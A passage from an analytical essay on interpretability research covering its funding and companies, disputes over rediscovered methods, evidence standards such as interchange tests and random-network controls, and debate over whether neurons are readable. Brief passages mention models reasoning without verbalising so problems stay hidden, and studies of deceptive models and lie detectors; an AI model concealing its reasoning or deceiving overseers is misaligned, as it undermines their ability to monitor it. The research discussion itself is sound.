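Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have granted millions of dollars for mechanistic research. Saphra and Wiegreffe name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders. They also say that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has been an important way for people from outside machine learning to enter the field since 2021.

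Private investors have since put in far more. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, among the company's partners.

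Goodfire uses interpretability partly for scientific discovery. Its researchers studied a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The goal of this work is to learn about biology from the model rather than to study the model's safety. Goodfire also sells tools for correcting and monitoring models, and reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations by using interpretability in training.

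At Anthropic, the most pressing uses of interpretability concern model misbehaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that models increasingly reason without putting that reasoning into words, so their output may no longer reveal a problem. Investigators also need to know why a model took an unwanted action, and often what it was "thinking" at the time.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other organisations would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The same month, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

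An evaluator has an obvious conflict of interest if its client might buy it and the client's main rival has invested in it. OpenAI's rules for the assessments sensibly include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But Goodfire's experience studying the internals of other companies' models is one reason to hire it, and few organisations have both that experience and full independence.

### Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists

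Most researchers who compare models with brains work at universities and medical institutes, and they publish in scientific journals as well as at machine-learning conferences. For instance, the comparison of 43 language models with brain recordings appeared in *PNAS*, and the microprocessor study appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology*. Their annual conference, Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, began in 2017. Many of these researchers want to explain human cognition and use a language model as a testable theory of it. Others, such as Vilas and colleagues, want to apply the standards of neuroscience to the study of AI.

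Mechanistic interpretability may draw more on neuroscience than most of its researchers recognise. They often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no settled concepts or standards yet. Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field inherited nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Adam Shai replied in the comments that this would be unfortunate, because decades of research have shown how hard it is to explain how brains compute.

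The history of sparse autoencoders supports Sharkey's view. Barez and colleagues trace the method to 1996 work on sparse coding, in which Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed how a system trained on natural images could develop detectors like those in the visual cortex. It is less clear that other ideas came from neuroscience. In 1991, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis to follow a recurrent network's hidden states as it read a sentence word by word. His study could count as cognitive science, linguistics or AI. So some ideas that the schools seem to have borrowed from one another instead come from a shared past, when the fields were less separate.

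### The charge of rediscovery

When the safety-motivated community began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it ignored their work. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a 2023 paper on reading and controlling representations important, but said it failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

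Several of the specific complaints are justified:

- Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.
- Steering vectors were the subject of a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, a year before the safety community made them popular.
- SPINE, a 2018 method, used a sparse autoencoder to turn word vectors into more readable ones. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of satirical verses on a Stanford website, mocks the later enthusiasm with the line "SPINE set the rules way back, but now it's cool."
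- Sanjeev Arora and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the vector for an ambiguous word holds its several meanings in "superposition".

Old debates returned along with the methods. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and debated which controls probes needed. Results from networks with random weights later raised the same doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Saphra and Wiegreffe also see recent calls to test SAE features by intervention as repeating earlier efforts to test what probes had found.

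This separation meant that newcomers who didn't know the older literature could repeat mistakes others had learned to avoid. It also made it harder to give credit fairly. A graduate student whose method becomes famous under someone else's name may lose citations and job offers.

The charge is weaker for results than for ideas. NLP researchers had already catalogued what individual attention heads do, but the work on induction heads explained how two heads in different layers cooperate. Arora and colleagues described superposition in word vectors, while Elhage and colleagues used small networks to show when training produces it. A 34-million-entry dictionary for a working commercial model is also a different achievement from SPINE, though the principle is similar.

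The newcomers also brought people and money. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who document the complaints in detail, credit them with interpretability's new popularity and much of its recent growth. Students and funders were looking for the word "mechanistic", so NLP researchers had a reason to adopt it too. This support may not last. Many of the newcomers work on interpretability because they hope it will prevent a catastrophe, but some people in the safety community doubt that it will. If that doubt spreads, Saphra and Wiegreffe expect many researchers to leave and some of the money to disappear.

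### Shared papers, tools and staff

The two language-model communities have moved much closer since 2023. That year, BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the differences between the two communities, and its proceedings included a paper by Nanda and colleagues. At the 2025 workshop, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski presented a software library for finding circuits, which they wrote with Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic. The workshop also ran a competition to locate circuits in language models. The attribution school took part too, with You et al. presenting their study of relevance propagation.

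The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, including Naomi Saphra, Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. One author is at both MIT and Anthropic, and others work at start-ups, universities and non-profit laboratories. The 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues had a similarly mixed group, with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and several safety organisations. Such papers are good evidence that researchers now talk to one another, though a survey with many authors may have to smooth over their disagreements.

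People move between companies as well. Tom McGrath led a research team at Google DeepMind before becoming Goodfire's chief scientist. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original Circuits articles at OpenAI, is now at Goodfire. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Cammarata's work particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during the company's talks with Goodfire.

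Olah meant the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the field from feature attribution, but the two schools now share methods. Attribution patching relies on gradients, and Anthropic's J++ lens uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.

The schools still differ in where they publish and who writes their papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that mechanistic researchers preferred general machine-learning conferences, or their own workshops, to specialised NLP venues. Neuroscientists comment on the laboratories' work more often than they co-author it. Dehaene and Naccache's response to the workspace study is one example.

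The reading list for a reproducibility challenge at BlackboxNLP (2026) is a fair example of the mixture. It includes LessWrong posts by Nanda and Wes Gurnee, conference papers, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. That title refers to a well-known cautionary study in neuroscience, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without the proper statistical corrections, found apparent brain activity.

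## Which evidence shows that an explanation is true

The schools now share papers and staff, but they still disagree about how much evidence is needed to show that an explanation is true. Suppose a researcher claims that a model uses a representation of plural subjects to choose its verbs. Some would accept a successful probe as proof. Others would also require that changing the representation changes the verb. The strictest standard is a full causal match, in which changing any step of a proposed algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the model.

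*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The model might refuse because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. A probe for toxicity could succeed in either case, since the two properties tend to occur together. But a model that responds to toxicity itself is much more likely to behave well on unfamiliar requests.

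### From correlation to a full causal match

The table lists the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open | Who usually offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A probe reads plurality on new sentences | Whether the model uses the information | Representation analysis; comparisons of models with brains |
| An intervention that changes the output | Removing a unit disrupts verb agreement | What the unit does | All the schools that work on a model's internals |
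| An intervention with a specific predicted result | Swapping "Texas" features for "California" features changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" | Whether the rest of the account is right | Mechanistic interpretability; the global workspace study |
| A full causal match | Every variable in a proposed algorithm passes every swap | Whether another algorithm would pass too | Mechanistic interpretability, usually on a sample of swaps |

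Feature attribution is harder to classify. Mueller and colleagues group LIME and SHAP with the correlational methods of the 2010s. This seems a little harsh, since both methods intervene by changing the input and rerunning the model. Their main limitation is that they provide no evidence about the model's internal parts. Mueller and colleagues also class sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as correlational, although most people think of them as a mechanistic tool. An SAE feature provides causal evidence only when someone changes it and observes the effect.

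### Causal mediation

Causal mediation analysis gives interventions a common measure. An input affects the output through many intermediate parts, or mediators. The indirect effect of a mediator z is the difference in the output when a researcher forces z to take another value:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input and m is the measured output, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". The value of z is z₁ in a normal run and z₂ when the researcher intervenes. In activation patching, z₂ comes from another prompt.

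In the four-case network, setting h2 to 0 at (1,1) has an indirect effect of 0 − 2 = −2. At (1,0), setting h2 to 0 has no effect, while setting it to 1 has an effect of 1 − (−1) = 2. An indirect effect therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement value.

An indirect effect also doesn't show what a part does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role, using zebra finches as an example. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region soon recovers. The sudden change disturbs downstream regions, so its effect is a poor guide to the silenced region's function.

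### The interchange test

Causal abstraction requires researchers to state a whole algorithm and show that parts of the network behave like its variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe the standard test, which they adapt from work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues:

1. Write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. Match each variable to a group of units, and decide which activations stand for which value.
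3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
4. Run the algorithm on the source and record the value of one variable. Then run it on the base with that value forced in, and note the answer.
5. Do the same in the network with the matching units.
6. Check whether the two answers agree, and repeat for other pairs of inputs and other variables.

The score for a variable is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the answers agree:

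IIA = (1/N²) · Σ [algorithm's answer = network's answer]

N is the number of possible inputs, and the sum runs over every pair of base and source.

For the four-case network, the algorithm could be "count the active inputs, then subtract 2 if both are on", with the count matched to h1 and "both on" matched to h2. If the base is (1,0) and the source is (1,1), replacing the base's "both on" value with the source's makes the algorithm give 1 − 2 = −1. The network also gives −1 when h2 is set to 1, its value for the source. Each variable has 16 base-source pairs, and the algorithm and network agree on all 32 swaps.

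This test is much more demanding than a single ablation because the algorithm has to predict what happens in states that no ordinary input produces. With large models, researchers can test only a sample of pairs.

### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

A method that explains what a model has learned should find nothing to explain in an untrained model. Adebayo and colleagues applied this test to saliency maps, and later researchers extended it to probes, SAEs and causal methods.

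*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 salmon study by Bennett and colleagues. The study's analysis left out the correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, about 50 of every 1,000 unrelated brain regions will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

In interpretability, a network with random weights takes the place of the salmon. The paper describes a test in which researchers train the same probe on a trained model and on 100 randomised copies, then calculate

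p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / 101

| Property | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is reliably better |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Probes do well, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are reliably better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, in Pythia-160M | Even the input embeddings do far better | The final layers are reliably better |

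BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results, but a probe that beats random guessing is weak evidence that training produced the representation. A word like "terrible" reveals a good deal about a review, and that information can survive many random layers. In the geography test, the randomised copies kept the trained input embeddings. Those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe could still explain about 38% after all the random layers.

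Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise. Researchers can separately test how much of the probe's success depends on the model's training by making comparisons with randomised networks.

SAEs raise a similar concern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the models after training, before any training, and in two versions with re-randomised weights. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so no word had a consistent representation.

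To score the features, a language model wrote a description of each one from examples of text that activated it. It then used that description to judge whether marked words in further examples activated the feature. For the largest model studied, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance.

The features themselves were less alike. In the randomised models, features tended to respond to one word or a few. For example, one feature from an untrained model responded to "papers" in text about abrasive papers, proofreading and vehicle documents. It was easy to describe, but it tracked the word rather than any one meaning. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some were still easy to describe.

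Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs have found learned features. They mention two earlier studies in which trained and random networks differed, one on one-layer language models and the other on models that play chess. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but thought the automatic scoring partly explained them. This is plausible, since the scoring rewards features that are easy to describe, such as those for single words.

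Instead of randomising the model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE. Some versions could not change their random dictionary directions at all, and others could change them only slightly. A third group had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determined when each feature became active. They compared these restricted SAEs with fully trained ones on real language models:

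| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row matters most because it measures the effects of interventions. Even a successful edit is weak evidence that the SAE found the model's own features.

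The comparison is less damaging than it looks because one of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but a direction can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. That is far more than two random directions would have in a space with over 2,000 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data they built from 3,200 known features. This test provides stronger evidence because the researchers knew which features the SAEs should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

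A full causal match can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. The weak point is the second step of the interchange test. If researchers allow a complicated enough mapping between activations and variables, the mapping itself can perform the computation that they attribute to the network.

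### Many explanations for one network

Even in a network that has learned its task, several explanations can pass the same test. As the probing example showed, there are two ways to read the output of the four-case network:

h1 − 2·h2 = (h1 − h2) − h2

The left side is "count minus twice both", and the right side is "at least one minus both". Both pass the interchange test, but they give different results when someone swaps "both on":

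| Base | Source | Description | Quantity held fixed | New (h1, h2) | Predicted and actual y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (1,1) | Count minus twice both | h1 = 1 | (1,1) | −1 |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | At least one minus both | h1 − h2 = 1 | (2,1) | 0 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | Count minus twice both | h1 = 2 | (2,0) | 2 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | At least one minus both | h1 − h2 = 1 | (1,0) | 1 |

Each description correctly predicts the results of its own swaps. One might prefer the count because it is the activation of a unit, while no unit computes h1 − h2. One might instead prefer "at least one" because its swaps in the table produce hidden states that also occur in normal runs, while the swaps for the count do not.

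Even if each variable must have its own unit, a test that compares only "yes" and "no" answers doesn't show which explanation is true. If any h1 above ½ means "at least one on" and h2 means "both on", the rule "at least one but not both" agrees with the network on all 32 swaps, just as the count does.

Méloux and colleagues counted alternative explanations in small trained networks. In a network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations in all. When they instead started with two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect interchange score.

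As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit from another of their networks, and the first two differ only in the output gate. The two gates would give different answers if both units feeding the output were off, but none of the four inputs produces that state, so both interpretations fit everything the circuit normally does. Forcing both units off would show which gate better describes the network. Some of the disagreement is real, however, because other interpretations in the list assign different operations to the hidden units.

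Language models have alternative circuits too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* examines how GPT-2 completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". The researchers found one circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits scored 100%. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in the two combined. The researchers later found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they added more circuits. One circuit had only three connections, and the search could still find good circuits after the researchers ruled out any one of the three.

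The paper concludes that a model can have many valid mechanisms for one task, and that all of them contribute during normal operation. Its results clearly count against calling any one of these circuits *the* mechanism, but the claim about normal operation is less secure. Removing the first circuit left 93% of the second in place, along with the rest of the model, yet accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance for a choice between two names. Either the few connections that the circuits share are disproportionately important, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. Choosing a few connections out of about 32,500 to maximise performance is also a kind of training, and it might create a circuit that the intact model never uses.

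### Stated alternatives and a logic of inference

Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to do this by treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would report their uncertainty and test the result against specific alternatives, such as random weights, shuffled labels or a partly trained copy of the model. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them.

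Many of these checks take little compute because they need no retraining. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

However, random copies only help to rule out false discoveries. Researchers need new interventions to choose between explanations that all fit. The paper shows this with a system in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. Keeping only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does keeping only B. A preference for simplicity can't decide between them because they are interchangeable. But forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which an explanation containing only B can't account for. The corresponding test on B rules out an explanation containing only A, so the correct explanation includes both.

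Hu and colleagues describe a real experiment with the same logic. While a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of its brain show similar preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. So either half can maintain the plan and restore the other. If the researchers had silenced only one half, they could have concluded that it was unimportant.

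In the two-node example, it is clear which interventions to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that finding them in a large network, where backup routes may work only in some contexts, is still an open problem. The procedure also lets researchers define the task so that their preferred explanation comes out best, as long as they disclose the definition. Disclosure helps careful readers, but readers who can't rerun the analysis may not be able to tell how much the definition affected the result.

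Hu and colleagues propose a sequence of questions instead of a statistical test. After researchers find information in a model, they should check whether later parts of the model use it, what operation each part performs, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same across training runs or models. They should also treat their choice of measurement as part of the evidence.

The question about stability partly addresses non-uniqueness. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while its components changed. Similarly, separately trained SAEs may learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces. A claim about the algorithm or subspace could then be true even if no particular list of components is. However, the sequence has no stopping rule, so two groups could follow it and still disagree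 about whether they have enough evidence.

### Experiments that could separate rival explanations

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A monitor for harmful requests needs only a correlation that holds on new traffic. To claim that an attention head matters, researchers need to intervene on it. To claim that a model follows a particular algorithm, they need a causal match between the two, a method that finds no such match in random networks, and a comparison with the best rival algorithms. Many disputes arise because researchers make claims that need stronger evidence than they have.

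The two GPT-2 circuits would be a good test case for the claim that one task has many mechanisms. Researchers could predict how changing connections that belong to only one circuit would affect the answers on new prompts, then make those changes while leaving the rest of the model running. If the predictions held for only one circuit, the other would be a route that the model could use but normally doesn't. If they held for both, a complete explanation would have to include both. If they failed for both, the circuits were probably artifacts of the search, and running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would help confirm this.

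No experiment of this kind can distinguish between the two descriptions of the four-case network, because they are the same formula with the terms grouped differently. Choosing between them means deciding whether to treat h1 or h1 − h2 as one of the network's parts.

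## Which unit or level an explanation should use

An explanation of the four-case network can use individual neurons, such as h1, or a direction across several units, such as h1 − h2. Researchers can also explain large models by circuits, or in psychological terms, as when they say that a model suspects it is being tested.

Some of these explanations are compatible because they answer different questions about the same system, while others are competing ways to divide up the same activations. Since October 2026, researchers have publicly debated whether individual neurons, which much of the field had abandoned as units of explanation, are good units after all.

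### Marr's levels and the tools for each

Marr's three levels separate what a system does and why (computational), the procedure it follows (algorithmic) and the parts that carry it out (implementation). Comparing the four-case network with two others shows how the levels can vary. The "split" network replaces h1 with two identical copies, each with half the output weight, so y = ½·h1 + ½·h1′ − 2·h2. The "difference" network is the rival from the section on mechanistic interpretability, y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

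| Network | Four original cases | y at the new input (2,0) | y at (1,1) without the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all correct | 0 | −2 |
| Split | all correct | 0 | −1 |
| Difference | all correct | 2 | 0 |

All three networks solve the same problem. The original and the split network also follow the same algorithm, and anyone who knows it can predict that both will output 0 at (2,0). Predicting the effect of removing a unit also requires knowing how the network implements the algorithm.

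He and colleagues propose that researchers state which level a study addresses and choose their tools to match. They use deception as an example:

| Level | Questions about a deceptive model | Suitable tools |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What counts as lying for an AI system? What determines whether the model lies? | Behavioural experiments |
| Algorithmic | How does the model represent the truth and the intention to deceive, and how do the two combine? | Decoding models, the geometry of activations |
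| Implementation | Which layers, units and attention heads carry this out, and are they concentrated in one place? | Tests of what units respond to, lesions |

The levels also limit one another. A clear account of the task rules out many algorithms, and so does the hardware. For instance, a transformer runs each of its blocks only once per token, so an explanation of how it produces a single token cannot involve more successive steps than the blocks can perform.

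He et al. observed in 2024 that most interpretability research dealt with implementation, and that the computational level was relatively neglected. The lie detectors that responded to obedience instead of honesty suggest that this neglect matters. If their designers had first worked out how obedience and honesty differ, they would have known which training examples they needed.

### Two views of the brain

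Marr's levels leave open whether the parts of an explanation should be neurons, directions or something larger. Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement, which David Barack and John Krakauer described in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). On the "Sherringtonian" view, named after the reflex researcher Charles Sherrington, specific cells process signals and pass them to others through specific connections. On the "Hopfieldian" view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, the activity of a whole population of cells is a point in a space, and thinking is movement within such spaces or transformations between them. The connections between individual cells are secondary on this view. Barack and Krakauer think only the Hopfieldian view can explain cognition.

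A Sherringtonian would explain the four-case network by saying that each input excites h1, and that h2 becomes active only when both inputs are on and then inhibits the output. A Hopfieldian would say that the hidden layer folds the plane of inputs. The four corners of the square land on three points, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1), and the line h1 − 2·h2 = ½ separates the middle point from the other two. Before the fold, no straight line could separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. This account explains why the hidden layer makes the problem solvable. It also fits the split network, where the inputs again land on three points that a flat surface can divide. The Sherringtonian account is better for predicting the effect of cutting a connection.

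Circuit research resembles the Sherringtonian view. The Hopfieldian view inspired representation engineering, as He and colleagues note, and Zou and colleagues' methods for reading and steering honesty don't require knowing how units are connected. But the match is loose, because attribution graphs mix the two views. Their arrows stand for specific connections, while many of their nodes are directions spread over a whole population of units.

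### The complex-systems argument

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for working from the top down in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Hendrycks also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, a paper on the approach the article recommends over mechanistic interpretability.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to other complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Such systems have huge numbers of components with weak, nonlinear connections, and their important properties appear only at a larger scale. Drivers often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that an AI model's decisions have explanations a person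 could grasp.

They also argue that a useful explanation must leave out some of a model's behaviour, because it has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. The explanation will tend to omit unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

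Their last argument is that explanations based on small parts of a model have a poor track record. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that handled one task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset but a different meaning on another. DeepMind also reduced its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025 after disappointing results.

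The argument about unusual cases is the most serious for anyone who hopes to certify a model as safe, but it applies at least as strongly to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty compresses a model far more than a circuit does, and the lie detectors failed on the kind of unusual case that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

The compression argument is weaker because few mechanistic explanations try to cover a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues' account of how Claude infers Austin from Dallas covers one prompt, and it correctly predicted the effect of replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California. A person can also understand how a library arranges its books without memorising their contents.

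The comparison with other sciences doesn't clearly favour working from the top down either. Weather models leave out individual molecules but rely on physical laws about how air moves and exchanges heat. He and colleagues illustrate emergence with flocking birds, and say that nobody could discover a rule such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" by studying one bird. That is true, but the rule describes what each bird does, and it explains the flock because it connects the behaviour of individual birds to that of the group.

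The record is also more mixed than the article suggests. Its list of failures includes saliency maps, which belong to feature attribution. Its example is guided backpropagation, which failed a random-weights test that plain gradients passed. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep working after losing entire layers. Like the backup attention heads, this shows that models have spare capacity, which makes single lesions hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the layers have no identifiable functions.

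### Whether neurons are readable

In October 2023, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", a view that shaped the next three years of research. Their reason was that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

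Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, rejected it in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's neurons were confusing because faults in the network's design had crowded its later layers, not because of superposition, the storage of more internal features than there are units. Cammarata adds that weak tools made those layers look worse. After retraining the network with newer design features but the same size and training data, Cammarata reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated ones.

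For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The term "pole" comes from the design of modern MLPs, in which each neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

and adds a·w to the residual stream. Here x is the vector the MLP reads, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, w is its fixed output vector, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Since a can be positive or negative, the neuron can add w or subtract it, and Cammarata counts the two signs as separate poles.

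Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up also detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible for that neuron, but people can nearly always think of a link between two topics after the fact. The percentages also depend on judgment, as Cammarata partly concedes, because someone has to decide how weak an activation to count and what to regard as a single function.

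The essay attracted excitement and criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also complained that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

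### Tests of the claim about neurons

Goodfire's technical paper followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. They report three main results:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.
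- Most neurons had either one role or one role that mattered far more than the rest. They judged this by tracing what activated a neuron and what later parts did with its output, as well as by the text it responded to.
- AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire on a passage or whether the passage was random text. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

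The 73% figure is the best evidence because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model. The 95% figure is less impressive because text about the Titanic is easy to tell apart from random text. Passages about other shipwrecks would be a much harder test of the description. An average error can also hide serious damage to a skill the test text rarely requires.

The share of neurons a model needs depends on which neurons one counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left one component untouched, a "shared expert" MLP that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%, although a better ranking reduces the share needed to 12%.

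The same post measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within a 2.9% rise in error. Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number rose less in three other families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. So even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a complete account of one token in the largest Gemma model would be about 286,000 lines long.

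A researcher who wants to explain one behaviour may need far fewer units. As inneratom-ai acknowledges, researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and faithful. Earlier comparisons of neurons with SAEs often measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed.

Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs but look much simpler when judged by their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that becomes active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it promotes the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. However, they read the outputs with the J-lens, which describes a vector by the words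 it promotes and may miss an effect that no single word expresses.

These results are hard to reconcile with the older view that neurons are mixtures, contributing to different features in different contexts. Anthropic researchers had restated that view as recently as August 2026, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). They added that even a perfect list of features would leave the weights hard to read, because features communicate through the narrow residual stream, where unrelated ones end up connected. The same problem would presumably affect perfectly readable neurons.

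The best unit may also depend on the part of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to be stored in overlapping directions in the residual stream, where saving space matters much more, but not in the MLPs, where overlap would create too much interference. If so, an explanation could use neurons within each MLP and directions in the residual stream.

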